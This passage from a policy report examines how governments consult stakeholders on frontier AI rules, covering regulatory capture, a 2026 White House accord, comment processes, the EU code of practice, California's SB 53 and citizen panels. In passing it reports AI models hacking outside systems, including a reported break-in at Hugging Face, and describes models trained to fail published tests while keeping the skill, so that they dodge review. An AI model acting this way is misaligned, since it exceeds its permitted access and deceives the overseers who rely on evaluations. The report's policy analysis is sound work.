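| Civil society groups | Complaints from many people, and how companies kept earlier promises | Stricter rules, members, donations | Arguments on behalf of people who can't attend |
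| State governments | What their own AI laws have turned up, and local harms | Keeping their powers | Notice of conflicts with state law |
| Allied governments and foreign users | Attacks and uses abroad; in some cases their own test results | Continued access, or business for their own developers | Warning that foreign customers will leave or governments will retaliate |
| The general public | Which risks people will put up with, and for what | Safety, cheaper services, jobs | A test of whether people share the officials' value judgments |

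Nearly everyone with useful knowledge also has something to gain from the policy, so excluding people for that reason would leave hardly anyone to consult. It is usually better to consult someone with the opposite interest as well.

Officials can easily overlook the developers' own staff because they assume the chief executive speaks for the company. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a September 2026 New York Times report that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An official who spoke to those executives at the time might never have heard about the warnings. Agencies therefore need a way for employees to speak to them without the employer's permission.

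Agreement among civil society groups is significant because they often disagree. On September 16, 2026, twenty of them sent Senate leaders a letter, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The signers ranged from Public Citizen and Consumer Reports to the Institute for Family Studies. They wanted binding safety standards set by the government rather than AI companies, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for the states to go further than Congress. The signers were clear about who should hold power but didn't suggest where to set a technical threshold, so officials would still need to consult the researchers about that.

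### Regulatory capture

A company that gets the policy it asked for may have been right, so its success alone does not prove regulatory capture, the steering of policy towards an industry's interests. Critics sometimes allege capture on that basis anyway. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a stricter test, under which anyone alleging capture should show what the public interest required, that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest, and that the industry intended and worked for this shift.

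With frontier AI, this could happen without bribery or even much lobbying. A developer builds its model in private, so at first it holds nearly all the evidence and chooses which dangers to test for and which results to pass on. An agency with few testers of its own starts from those results and tends to adopt the developer's methods and vocabulary too. The agency will also want early access to the next model, and if the developer can refuse, officials have a reason not to annoy it. After a couple of years, they may sincerely see the risks much as the developer does, and a critic who has read only the public documents will seem badly informed to them.

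Developers also have a commercial reason to want a close relationship with the government. A Just Security essay argues that the leading firms gain more from influencing executive discretion than they might from comprehensive legislation, because a partnership with the White House helps them keep out competitors. Executive Order 14409 has no criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" who get early access to new models. The law firm A&O Shearman advised companies to approach the agencies "proactively" and position themselves for selection, which will be harder for small firms. The essay's argument is about incentives, though, and it has no data on which companies were selected.

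For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how industry influences policy. Fifteen described agenda-setting, in which companies shape which problems officials take up. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, ten the capture of academic research and nine the management of information. The interviews are good evidence of how influence might work, but they can't show how often it succeeds.

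Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against business lobbying, counted the meetings on AI that senior European Commission officials held in 2023. Of 97 meetings, 84 were with companies and trade associations, 12 with civil society groups and one with academics or research institutes. The group is not neutral, and the count measures access rather than influence. Still, the imbalance looks very similar to the one Wagner and her colleagues found before American air pollution rules were published.

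A third kind of study traces what happened to a particular lobbying request. In 2023 *Time* magazine obtained a paper that OpenAI had sent to European officials the year before, arguing that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 were not in themselves high-risk under the planned AI Act. The text the European Parliament approved in 2023 no longer treated such systems as inherently high-risk, though it placed some duties on their makers. Microsoft and Google had lobbied for similar changes, so nobody can tell how much OpenAI's paper influenced the text.

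None of this research quite passes Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, largely because people disagree about what the public interest in AI requires. But it does show that companies get far more access than anyone else and use that access to ask for lighter rules. An official can reasonably guard against capture without waiting for proof that it has happened.

People who defend relying on developers usually argue that only developers know their models. In September 2026, President Trump told reporters that it was very hard for someone to come in and get into models this complex (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). He has a point, because outsiders usually can't see how a company trained a model or what went wrong in early versions. An agency that refused to talk to developers would make avoidable mistakes.

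But outsiders find things that developers miss, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5 two days after its release. Developers also don't know how a rural hospital repairs its computers or how much risk the public should bear, and their executives may not pass on what their staff know. So officials should ask developers for facts early and in detail, have someone independent check the most important ones, and treat the companies' policy advice as coming from one interested party among several.

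### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

On September 29, 2026, President Trump held a lunch on AI at the White House. That summer OpenAI had disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and other developers had since reported their own incidents. Several industry leaders, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, had called for slower development. The lunch produced a short document called the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, after Trump's new name for AI.

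For *Full list of attendees at White House AI lunch*, Isenstadt and Curi (2026) obtained the list of 31 people who had accepted invitations. Everyone they named was an official, executive or investor. The officials included the vice president, the Treasury and Commerce secretaries and the National Cyber Director. The business guests came from AI developers, chipmakers such as Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, and software and investment firms. They named nobody from a university, trade union, consumer group, state government or allied country, and nobody who runs a hospital or power grid. The New Indian Express' *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet* reported two women among the guests.

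Six executives signed the document alongside Trump: Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Musk for xAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Greg Brockman for OpenAI. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch but did not sign it.

ANI's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes much of the text. Each company that trains and deploys frontier models should set up "four layers of controls and audits":

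1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its makers intend), including in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that stop it from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and gets problems fixed.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment.
4. An independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from all of them.

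The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports. The accord says it "may make sense" to turn these steps into law later. Nobody announced any means of enforcement, and Trump called the document "morally binding". Under the four layers, the auditors' findings go to the company's own board, with no provision for sending them to the government or the public.

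Some critics objected mainly to who had been included. Representative Yvette Clarke, a Democrat, complained of "another closed-door meeting", according to Common Dreams (2026). Nautilus' *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked* reports that the psychologist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the industry, read the accord as an agreement "not to give the public a voice".

Others objected more to the contents. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor in Sydney, told the BBC that the accord lets companies define safety on their own terms. The governance researcher Luiza Jarovsky pointed out that it doesn't define "alignment" or "robust internal controls". Senator Elizabeth Warren called self-regulation a "recipe for disaster". Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the harm.

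The accord's defenders make different claims for it. David Sacks, Trump's adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Huang saw no conflict between safety and innovation. Zuckerberg and Amodei both called the accord a start, though Amodei had recently argued for regulating all American frontier developers. House Speaker Mike Johnson, who was at the lunch, had said the day before that heavy regulation would make the United States lose the race with China. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written from outside government and the industry, calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" that leaves other questions unanswered.

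A better argument for the guest list than most of these is that a company can promise only its own conduct, and the accord binds nobody else, even morally. If only those subjected to a decision have a claim to be consulted, the president invited everyone he needed to. He was also free to hear from competing companies that disagreed. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) contrasts Amodei and Musk, who wanted time for safety measures to catch up, with Huang and Zuckerberg, who played down the danger.

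This is unconvincing because the accord is more than a set of private promises. Basu describes it as formalising self-regulation as Washington's response to the recent failures, and Trump opposes legislation. If the promises take the place of a law, they affect everyone the law would have protected. The disagreement among the executives also didn't produce a stronger text. As Marcus noticed, the document doesn't mention slowing down, even though several of the companies were calling for it two weeks earlier.

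Local communities had an even clearer claim to be consulted. AP reports that, according to Trump, the executives had also agreed to ease opposition to data centres by giving more money to local schools or reducing energy costs. People living near the data centres might have preferred limits on water use, or no data centre at all, but none of the guests was there to speak for them. Their objections were well known, but those objections didn't show what terms they would accept.

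Including more people from now on wouldn't be hard. The companies have promised to keep meeting about standards, and those meetings will probably matter more than the lunch did. The government could ask the companies to include independent testers, hospital and utility operators and a consumer group, much as the European Union included academics and civil society when it drafted its code of practice for general-purpose AI.

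### Rules for choosing the list

An agency should publish its criteria before it chooses whom to consult. For the ban on foreign access, it might commit to hearing from the developer, a foreign user with no substitute, a tester who does no business with the developer, and a representative of the hospitals under attack. Outsiders could then point out a missing interest in time for the agency to add it, and could see if the agency had dropped one without saying so.

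The list of parties to consult should balance interests rather than numbers. Five large developers that all want a short review period will mostly repeat one another, so a sixth adds little. A rival developer isn't a good counterweight, because it may want a ban for commercial reasons and still share the others' dislike of audits. A more useful check is to list the main ways the decision could go wrong and make sure that those consulted include someone who would suffer from each.

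Everyone on the list should disclose who funds them. This includes professors with research grants or free computing time from a developer, and campaign groups whose donors have invested in AI or fear that it will cause a catastrophe. The US Food and Drug Administration encourages speakers at its advisory committees' public hearings to reveal financial ties to the company whose product is under review. Disclosure can show that apparently independent experts have the same sponsor, though it doesn't make anyone impartial.

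The agency should pay people who couldn't otherwise afford to take part. A developer can assign ten lawyers to a consultation, while a small clinic would have to take a doctor away from her patients. California's utilities commission compensates groups that represent customers if they contribute substantially to its decision and covering their own costs would cause them significant hardship. It normally pays them only afterwards, which is difficult for a group with no savings, so an AI agency might pay part of the money in advance.

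Paying participants can also bias a consultation. Under a 1975 law, the Federal Trade Commission paid some participants in its rulemaking, and critics complained that the agency favoured groups that already agreed with its staff. Congress later ended the programme. An agency can reduce this risk by having someone outside the team writing the policy choose whom to pay, and by funding at least one group likely to oppose the policy.

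## Collecting outside views and using them

Once an agency has decided whom to consult, it can invite written comments, have outsiders help draft the text, appoint a group of experts or convene a panel of citizens. These methods take different amounts of time and attract different people.

| Method | Steps | Time | Who turns up | How views reach the text | Signs of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
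| Written comment | The agency publishes a proposal, reads the comments and answers them | 30 to 60 days for comments, and often a year or more for the whole rule | Companies, trade associations, campaign groups and the people they mobilise | Officials decide which arguments justify a change | The agency cites many comments but changes little |
| Joint drafting | Independent chairs write a draft, participants criticise it, and the chairs revise it several times | Nine months or more | Companies that the text will cover, and groups with staff to spare | The chairs rewrite the text after each round | Some participants get private meetings while others walk out |
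| Expert group | A government appoints a few specialists, who publish a draft report, take comments and finish it | Six to nine months | Academics and well-informed organisations | Legislators or officials choose among the recommendations | They adopt the easy recommendations and skip the rest |
| Citizen panel | Organisers pick people at random and brief them, and the panel discusses the question and votes | A few months, mostly for preparation | People who would never send in a comment | Officials decide whether to follow the panel | The sponsor picks a harmless question or never replies |

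### Whether written comments change rules

Researchers have argued for decades about whose comments, if any, change American rules. In *A Bias Towards Business?*, Yackee and Yackee (2006) studied almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 rules from 1994 to 2001. They found that only business comments influenced the final rules, and that business had more influence on rules where it sent a larger share of the comments.

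Researchers can now use language models to analyse far more comments than that. *Who Really Shapes SEC Rules?*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog post by Downing, Pündrich and Voelcker, summarises their analysis of more than 65,000 letters on 417 rules that the SEC, the US financial markets regulator, proposed between 1995 and 2024. Firms agreed with the SEC's draft text 64% of the time, and retail investors (ordinary people who buy shares) 39%. Among answers to the same question, firms were 7.9 percentage points more likely than the average writer to agree with the draft, but only 1.2 points more likely to agree with the provisions the SEC adopted. When the SEC dropped a provision, retail investors were about 7 points more likely than average to have got the outcome they wanted.

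So firms had most of their advantage before the comment period opened. The ones that met SEC officials were about 7 points more likely to agree with the draft. About 15% of firms' answers came with such a meeting, compared with 1% of retail investors'. The study measures agreement rather than influence, and a firm may like a draft it did nothing to shape. But Wagner and her colleagues found the same pattern in air pollution rules. Firms' letters can still matter later. *Comments that Count*, a study of the SEC's rules on how companies are run, found that listed companies mostly wrote in favour of management, and that the SEC was more likely to cite their letters in final rules.

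Rules often change substantially after the agency proposes them. Leahey's *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule* compares 954 proposed rules from 2016 to 2026 with their final versions. Only 32% of the proposed obligations survived in recognisable form. Because far more obligations disappeared (about 13,700) than came back modified (about 2,050), Leahey describes the process as a filter rather than an edit. Some of the missing obligations may have survived in different words, which his method can't detect.

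It's harder to show that comments caused these changes. In *Who Gets Heeded?*, Fan and Yao (2026) analyzed 70,075 comments on 36 Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rules and matched comments to the particular obligations they discussed. The agency revised 69% of the obligations that five or more commenters addressed and 51.5% of the others. Within a single rule, however, the difference was statistically inconclusive, and most revisions were to obligations that no commenter had addressed. Whether commenters supported or opposed an obligation also made no clear difference. Fan and Yao think the main inequality comes earlier, because only some groups have the resources to find and contest the obligations that matter to them.

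An agency's citation of a comment is also weak evidence that the comment influenced the rule. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Alexander Love of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. About two-thirds of the agencies' citations to comments came without any change to the binding text. Love thinks agencies acknowledge comments partly to build a record that will stand up in court.

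In *When Will They Listen?*, a study of highly salient rules, Shapiro found that agencies made changes more than half the time when a comment only asked for clearer wording, but significantly less often when it asked for a change of policy. In *Why Comment?*, Kinnard (2026) found that the SEC's responses to letters from members of Congress depended more on the quality of the letter than on the power of the sender. This is mildly encouraging for a small hospital or university lab with something useful to report.

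Tran and her colleagues studied 2,664 substantive comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information to test whether AI developers overwhelm agencies with research that only they have the staff to produce. For comments of the same length, universities, civil society groups and government bodies cited more than twice as many sources as businesses did, and trade associations cited about 1.7 times as many. So companies don't seem to capture agencies by citing more research in written comments, though they may be able to influence them through meetings instead.

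An agency that wants comments to influence its policy should ask for them while it is still writing the proposal. It should also ask specific questions, since a hospital can say how many days it needs to repair its software much more easily than it can criticise a 200-page rule.

### Mass, fake and AI-written comments

Many comments come from campaigns that give supporters a letter to send. Holm and Goodwin's *Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (2025) describes research that found a huge gap between these letters, which contain little new information, and the very long comments that organised interests submit, apparently to prepare for lawsuits. Prasad's *Are Agencies Responsive to Mass Comment Campaigns?* reports on a study of about 1,000 campaigns aimed at 21 EPA proposals. Tran and her colleagues say that study found mass comments had little measurable influence on final rules.

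That seems mostly right, because the number of letters depends on who organised a campaign. *Public Pressure* found that most commenters supported draft policies under President Obama and opposed them under President Trump, which reflects the politics of the groups that mobilised them. But people who sign a form letter usually mean it, so a large campaign is a good reason to find out how many other people share the complaint, even though the number of letters is a poor measure of that.

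The worst known case of fakery happened in 2017, when the Federal Communications Commission proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from favouring some websites over others. The commission received more than 22 million comments, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies had produced about 8.5 million for repeal, many using real people's names without permission. A 19-year-old student had used software to submit 7.7 million against it. The commission repealed the rules, saying that it had considered the arguments rather than the number of comments. Even if the fakes didn't affect the result, they made it impossible to learn from the comments what people thought.

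Those fakes were fairly easy to spot because they repeated the same few sentences. In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used an early language model to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's health coverage for poor people. They made up more than half of the comments submitted, and the people he asked to pick out the fakes did no better than chance. He then told the government and withdrew the comments. Anyone can now do this in an afternoon with a much better model.

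*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes that agencies use AI too. Software would group comments by the issue they raise, flag near-duplicates that one organisation generated, and record how the agency dealt with each objection. The agency could count form letters as a sign of public concern without treating each one as separate technical evidence, and would disclose how much weight it gave each kind of comment. This could save staff a lot of time. The main danger is that the software will put an unusual objection into a familiar group, where nobody reads it, so staff should read at least a random sample from every group, as well as everything the software couldn't place.

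Sorting comments by argument also removes much of the incentive to cheat, because 10,000 letters making the same point count no more than one. It doesn't help when the writer's identity matters. For instance, if someone submits a comment in the name of a hospital that hackers have attacked, the agency has to call the hospital to confirm that the comment is real.

### The AI Action Plan

In January 2025 President Trump ordered his staff to write an AI Action Plan within 180 days. On February 6 the White House science office asked the public what the plan should contain, and accepted answers until March 15. NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, published 10,068 of them.

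In *The People Have Spoken*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) used a language model to sort the responses. They discarded 485 as unserious, off-topic or too vague. Of the rest, 16 came from large technology companies, 249 from smaller ones and venture capital firms, and 9,318 from everyone else, mainly individuals. Industry broadly wanted American leadership and light regulation, while civil society groups cared more about safety, accountability and copyright. Anthropic asked for mandatory testing of models for national security risks, but most of the other companies didn't.

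The White House published the plan on July 23. The privacy professionals' association IAPP compared it with the 755 comments from organisations. According to IAPP's *AI in every home*, the plan reflected widespread requests for AI education, for more electricity and data centres, and for cooperation between government and industry. It also gave high priority to opposing "woke AI", which only a few organisations had raised. It omitted three common requests, which were for guidance on copyright, a federal privacy law and limits on high-risk uses.

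Nearly all of the more than 9,000 individuals had complained about copyright, but the word doesn't appear in the plan. The administration had some reasons to discount them. Many probably took part in a campaign, and artists had more reason to write than people who were content with AI. In a speech on the day the plan came out, Trump also said copyright enforcement shouldn't go too far. A request for information, unlike a proposed rule, creates no duty to answer significant comments. But if officials had explained Trump's reasons in a paragraph of the plan, thousands of people would at least have known that someone had considered their objection.

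The request also came after the president had decided that the plan should remove barriers to American dominance, so people could suggest how to do that but could not really question it. OSTP (2025), the same science office, asked for comments again that September, on what regulatory reform was "necessary to promote AI innovation and adoption", which gave people who wanted stricter rules no obvious question to answer.

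Other countries have this problem too. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compared consultations on AI in Australia, Colombia and the United States. Australia received 510 submissions, an earlier American request about downloadable models received 326, and Colombia received 73, more than half of them from academics. None of the three governments did much to publicise its request or showed people how it had used their submissions. Australia made more effort than the others, holding a virtual town hall for 345 people and a series of roundtables, but it didn't name the participants.

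### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration issued its most ambitious AI export rule before taking comments on it. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (BIS, 2025) restricted exports of advanced chips to most of the world and added a control on the weights of the most advanced closed models. (Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model.) The rule took effect on January 13, 2025, a week before President Biden left office.

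Trade associations immediately objected in a letter to the president, published by NFTC (2025). They complained that BIS had neither issued a proposal nor consulted industry and academia, and that they had learned of the rule only the month before. SIA (2025), the association of American chipmakers, later called the rule "uninformed by accurate data".

The government replied that people would have plenty of time to comment before the rule affected them. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo pointed to a 120-day comment period, according to The Washington Times (2025), and BIS delayed most of the compliance duties for the same 120 days. The delay was a reasonable precaution that many interim rules lack. But BIS had already sorted countries into tiers and told their governments which tier they were in, so it would have been hard to redesign the rule in response to a comment. By mid-May the docket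 had only 67 comments, far fewer than the science office had just received on a plan with no legal force.

On May 13, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. BIS now said that the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier. Foreign governments and chipmakers could have made both points in 2024, when officials could still adjust the tiers. Earlier consultation would have shown whether the objections had good answers, though a new president with different views could have dropped the rule anyway.

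Commerce then abandoned the rule, again without taking comments, by announcing in a press release that it wouldn't enforce it. Pillsbury reports that Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, found this instruction to be a rule itself, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress. The original rule was still formally in place at the time of that decision because Commerce hadn't taken the steps needed to repeal it. Tech Jack Solutions' *US Commerce Department Withdraws AI Chip Export Rule* (2026) reports that Commerce withdrew a draft of a new global chip rule in March 2026 and announced no replacement. By then, exporters had spent more than a year preparing for rules that never applied.

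### Joint drafting: the EU code of practice

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them and respect copyright. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The act says little about how to do this, so it provides for a code of practice with the details. Developers that sign the code can use it to show that they obey the act, while others have to show this in some other way.

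The European Commission's AI Office began drafting its code of practice for general-purpose AI on September 30, 2024, with an online meeting of nearly 1,000 participants, including model developers, smaller businesses, academics, copyright holders and civil society groups. Four working groups covered transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical ways to reduce risks, and governance inside companies. The AI Office appointed 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and they wrote the text rather than the participants. They published drafts in November, December and March, taking written comments and holding meetings after each one. The final code appeared on July 10, 2025, more than two months after the legal deadline.

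The developers also had their own workshops with the chairs. In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl complained that this gave large technology companies privileged access. They said civil society groups mostly took part in big online meetings, where they could type questions and vote for other people's. The Commission had announced the workshops before the drafting began. It justified them on the grounds that the code was mainly addressed to developers, and it promised the other participants minutes of the discussions.

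That is a good reason to ask the developers about engineering, but the choice of which risks the code should cover concerns everyone. Early drafts listed large-scale discrimination among the risks that developers of the most powerful models had to assess, but the third draft moved it to an optional list. The final code names four risks that all these developers must assess: loss of control over the model, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They must also consider whether their models create other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but they have more discretion in deciding this. Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, left the process in protest at how little the code did about false information.

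Outsiders can't tell whether the workshops caused the change. The chairs may have decided on their own that the code should focus on dangers specific to very capable models. They could have made this easier to judge by publishing one more draft, because the text changed again between March and July and most participants had no chance to comment on the last version. Several members of the European Parliament complained that transparency provisions had disappeared so late.

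More than two dozen companies signed the code at the start of August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the act. The first list of signatories included no Chinese developer. Groups representing authors, musicians and publishers also rejected the code, saying it did too little to protect their work.

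A few refusals don't prove that the drafting failed, since a code that every company was happy to sign might not have required much of them. It matters more whether people with serious objections could see them considered. By that standard, the first three rounds were quite good and the last was poor. The method is too slow for an order that has to take effect within days, but a government could use it to write the general rules for such orders a year in advance.

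### Expert groups: from SB 1047 to SB 53

In 2024 California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire outside auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, objecting that it regulated models by their size and cost regardless of whether they were used in risky settings. The same day, he announced that he would get advice from a group of experts. The group was led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank.

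The group put a draft online in March 2025, with a feedback form, and accepted replies for about three weeks. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the final version, came out in June. The group received more than 60 submissions, at least a quarter each from academia, industry and civil society. That is a far better balance than in most American dockets, but the total is small and hardly any submissions came from ordinary residents. The report summarises the feedback and explains how the group used it. It doesn't name who said what, because the form had led people to expect privacy. Outsiders can therefore see that the group answered its critics, but can't tell whether it gave more ground to some of them than to others.

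The report took no position on any bill. State Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, then amended his new bill, SB 53, to follow much of the report. Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

| What the experts recommended | What SB 53 does |
|---|---|
| Make developers publish how they manage safety | Adopted. Large developers must publish a safety framework, and all developers of frontier models must publish a report with each new one |
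| Protect whistleblowers | Mostly adopted, but the main protections cover only employees who work on serious safety risks |
| Set up a system for reporting incidents | Adopted. Developers have 15 days to report a critical incident to the state's emergency office |
| Encourage outside testing, and protect the researchers who do it from legal threats | Mostly left out. Developers must disclose how far they used outside testers, but needn't use any, and the researchers get no new protection |
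| Don't rely only on computing power to decide which models the law covers, and update the threshold | Partly adopted. The law combines computing power with the developer's revenue, and a state agency recommends updates every year |

The legislature adopted the recommendations that mostly require companies to disclose information, and largely avoided the one that would let outsiders check those disclosures. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed this requirement before the final vote. A group of experts can't prevent legislators from choosing selectively, but it can make their choices visible by publishing its recommendations first, as this group did.

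The experts probably helped end the deadlock, because both the governor and the bill's author could say they were following independent advice. But SB 53 was also much milder than SB 1047, and might have passed without the experts' help.

### Citizen panels

All three methods mainly attract people who already care about AI policy. Organisers of a citizen panel avoid this by choosing members at random, usually adjusting the selection so that the panel resembles the population in age, sex, region and education. They give all members the same briefing and let them question experts. Members then discuss the issue in small groups and vote.

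Taiwan's March 2024 panel had an unusually clear connection to policy. Fraudsters had been using AI to fake investment advice from celebrities, and the digital ministry wanted to know what remedies people would accept. It sent text messages to 200,000 people and chose about 450 of the volunteers. They spent a day online in groups of around ten, with software managing the turns to speak. A large majority wanted online platforms to verify who was paying for an advertisement and to share liability for scams. In July the legislature passed a fraud law that requires platforms to verify advertisers and to disclose when an advertisement uses a deepfake. The panel was not the only reason for the law, because scams were already a political problem, but it showed legislators that people who had thought about the matter would accept tougher rules for platforms.

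In October 2023, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran a larger exercise for Meta, which wanted views on how its chatbots should behave. The 1,545 participants, from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, answered the same survey before and after a weekend of online discussion. American participants became somewhat more positive about AI's effects. After the discussion, majorities in each country supported letting a chatbot use past conversations to improve its answers and letting it seem human, as long as users knew. Meta had promised only to take the results into account, and no law followed.

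Meta also chose the topic, so the participants discussed how chatbots should treat their users, not whether the government should regulate Meta. Shifts in participants' opinions are only as trustworthy as the briefing they were given, so a sponsor with an interest in the answer shouldn't write the briefing alone. An agency could have a developer and one of its critics agree on the text, and print both positions side by side where they disagree.

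Panels of randomly chosen people are poor at technical questions, such as how to detect a model that hides its abilities. They are better at value judgments, such as how many harmless models it is worth delaying to catch one dangerous one.

### A 60-day consultation on a testing threshold

An agency with two months can combine parts of all four methods. Suppose Congress has given a US agency the power to test frontier models before release. The agency proposes to test every model that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, the figure that California uses. It has looked back at 40 models whose abilities are now well understood, 8 of which turned out to be dangerously good at hacking. The threshold would have caught 20 of the 40 models, including 6 of those 8. It would therefore have missed 2 dangerous models and delayed 14 harmless ones. (All the numbers and replies here are invented.)

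Before the first day, the agency finishes consulting other departments, recruits the citizen panel, and signs up six independent testers who take no money from developers.

| Date in 2027 | What happens | Who takes part | What the agency publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mon, Jan 11 (day 1) | Comments open | Anyone | The draft rule, a four-page summary in plain English, the results for the 40 models, the options it rejected and ten specific questions |
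| Tue, Jan 19 (day 9) | Staff hold an online briefing and answer questions | Anyone | A recording and written answers |
| Jan 20 to Feb 4 | Staff meet each group separately, for the same length of time | Large developers; small and open-weight developers; hospitals and utilities; security researchers; civil society groups; state officials | A note of each meeting within three days |
| Fri, Feb 5 (day 26) | The independent testers report on the threshold | The six testers | Their report, including any disagreements |
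| Feb 6–7 | The citizen panel learns about the problem | 40 people chosen at random | The briefing, and a survey of their views beforehand |
| Fri, Feb 12 (day 33) | The agency revises the draft | Agency staff | The new text with changes marked, and a first version of the log |
| Feb 20–21 | The panel discusses the revised draft and votes | The same 40 people | Its recommendations, the votes and a second survey |
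| Fri, Feb 26 (day 47) | Comments close | Anyone | All comments, apart from trade secrets |
| Fri, Mar 5 (day 54) | Staff send the draft log to the people it summarises, who have until March 10 to correct mistakes | Main commenters | Nothing yet |
| Thu, Mar 11 (day 60) | The agency announces its decision | The head of the agency | The final text, its reasons and the finished log |

Publishing the revised draft on day 33 is the most important step, because it gives people two weeks to object to the agency's new ideas as well as its old ones. It also reduces the risk that a court will find the final rule too different from the proposal. The EU's drafters left this step out at the end. If the revision changes most of the rule, two weeks won't be enough and the agency should extend the deadline. If the White House has to review the decision before it becomes law, the agency can still publish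 the log and its recommended text on day 60.

The log has one row for each main argument, however many people made it:

| Argument | Who made it | Answer | Change to the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some small models are dangerous too | Two university labs; the testers confirmed it | Accepted. A one-day screening test would have caught both of the dangerous models that the draft missed, at the cost of fully testing 3 more harmless ones | Smaller models take the screening test, and those that fail it get the full test |
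| Raise the threshold to 10<sup>27</sup> operations | Three large developers and their trade association | Rejected. This would have missed 5 of the 8 dangerous models. The agency will reconsider if developers supply test results that point the other way | None |
| Small firms can't afford the screening test | Four open-weight developers, commenting on the revised draft | Partly accepted. An exemption would let through one of the two dangerous small models, but the agency can pay | The agency runs the test free for firms below a revenue limit |
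| It is worth testing 3 more harmless models to catch 2 dangerous ones, but no test should drag on | The citizen panel, by 31 votes to 9 | Accepted | Testing ends after 30 days unless the agency gives written reasons to continue |
| Ban all new models | 31,000 nearly identical letters and 212 individual ones | Rejected. Congress gave the agency power to test models, not to ban them. The agency has told the relevant committees about the letters | None |
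| Warn hospitals when a test finds a flaw in their software | A hospital association | Outside this rule. The agency has passed it to CISA, which will reply by April 9 | None |

The agency needs to word its rejections with particular care. The developers who wanted a higher threshold can see which evidence counted against it and what new evidence they would need to reopen the question. If the agency had written only "We considered this comment and disagree," they would have learned nothing about its reasons and would reasonably suspect that nobody had read the comment.

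Staff will have only nine working days between the close of comments and the decision. If 50,000 distinct comments arrive instead of 500, announcing a later decision date is better than filling in the log without reading the comments.

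## Consulting when the material is secret

The 60-day timetable works only if the agency can publish its proposal and the test results behind it. When the tests are classified, the agency can't publish all of this, and most of the people it wants to consult don't have security clearance. The US government has had this problem with the testing scheme in Executive Order 14409, and by early December 2026 officials still hadn't published the voluntary framework.

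### Four things that may be secret

There are two good reasons to classify a test of hacking ability. The first is that publishing the test can make its results unreliable. Under the order, a high score brings a model under review, so a developer that wanted to avoid review could train its model to fail the published tasks while keeping the underlying skill. Models also learn from text on the internet, so they can be trained on the published questions by accident. The second reason is that adversaries could learn from a published test which attacks officials can detect, and even Hickok, a critic of the order, accepts this. A test that used software flaws nobody has fixed would be especially useful to them.

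Both reasons apply to the content of the tests, but less to the results, or at least to a summary of the results. CAISI used to publish assessments of Chinese models, including security weaknesses it had found in DeepSeek's. Budd, the Republican senator who backed the NSA's role, still asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible".

The threshold is a harder case. If it is a score, it means little to anyone who hasn't seen the test. If it describes an ability, such as breaking into a well-defended company network without human help, publishing it would tell developers much more. The main argument against publishing is that a developer could stop just short of the threshold. But Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) notes that officials may share the threshold with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so the firms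 best able to build a model near it will probably know it, and small developers will have to guess.

Decision criteria include the standard of evidence, the time limit and the qualifications of the "trusted partners" who get early access. A rule that a partner must run a hospital or a power grid would probably not help an attacker. A list of the partners' names is more sensitive, since each partner may hold an unreleased model worth stealing.

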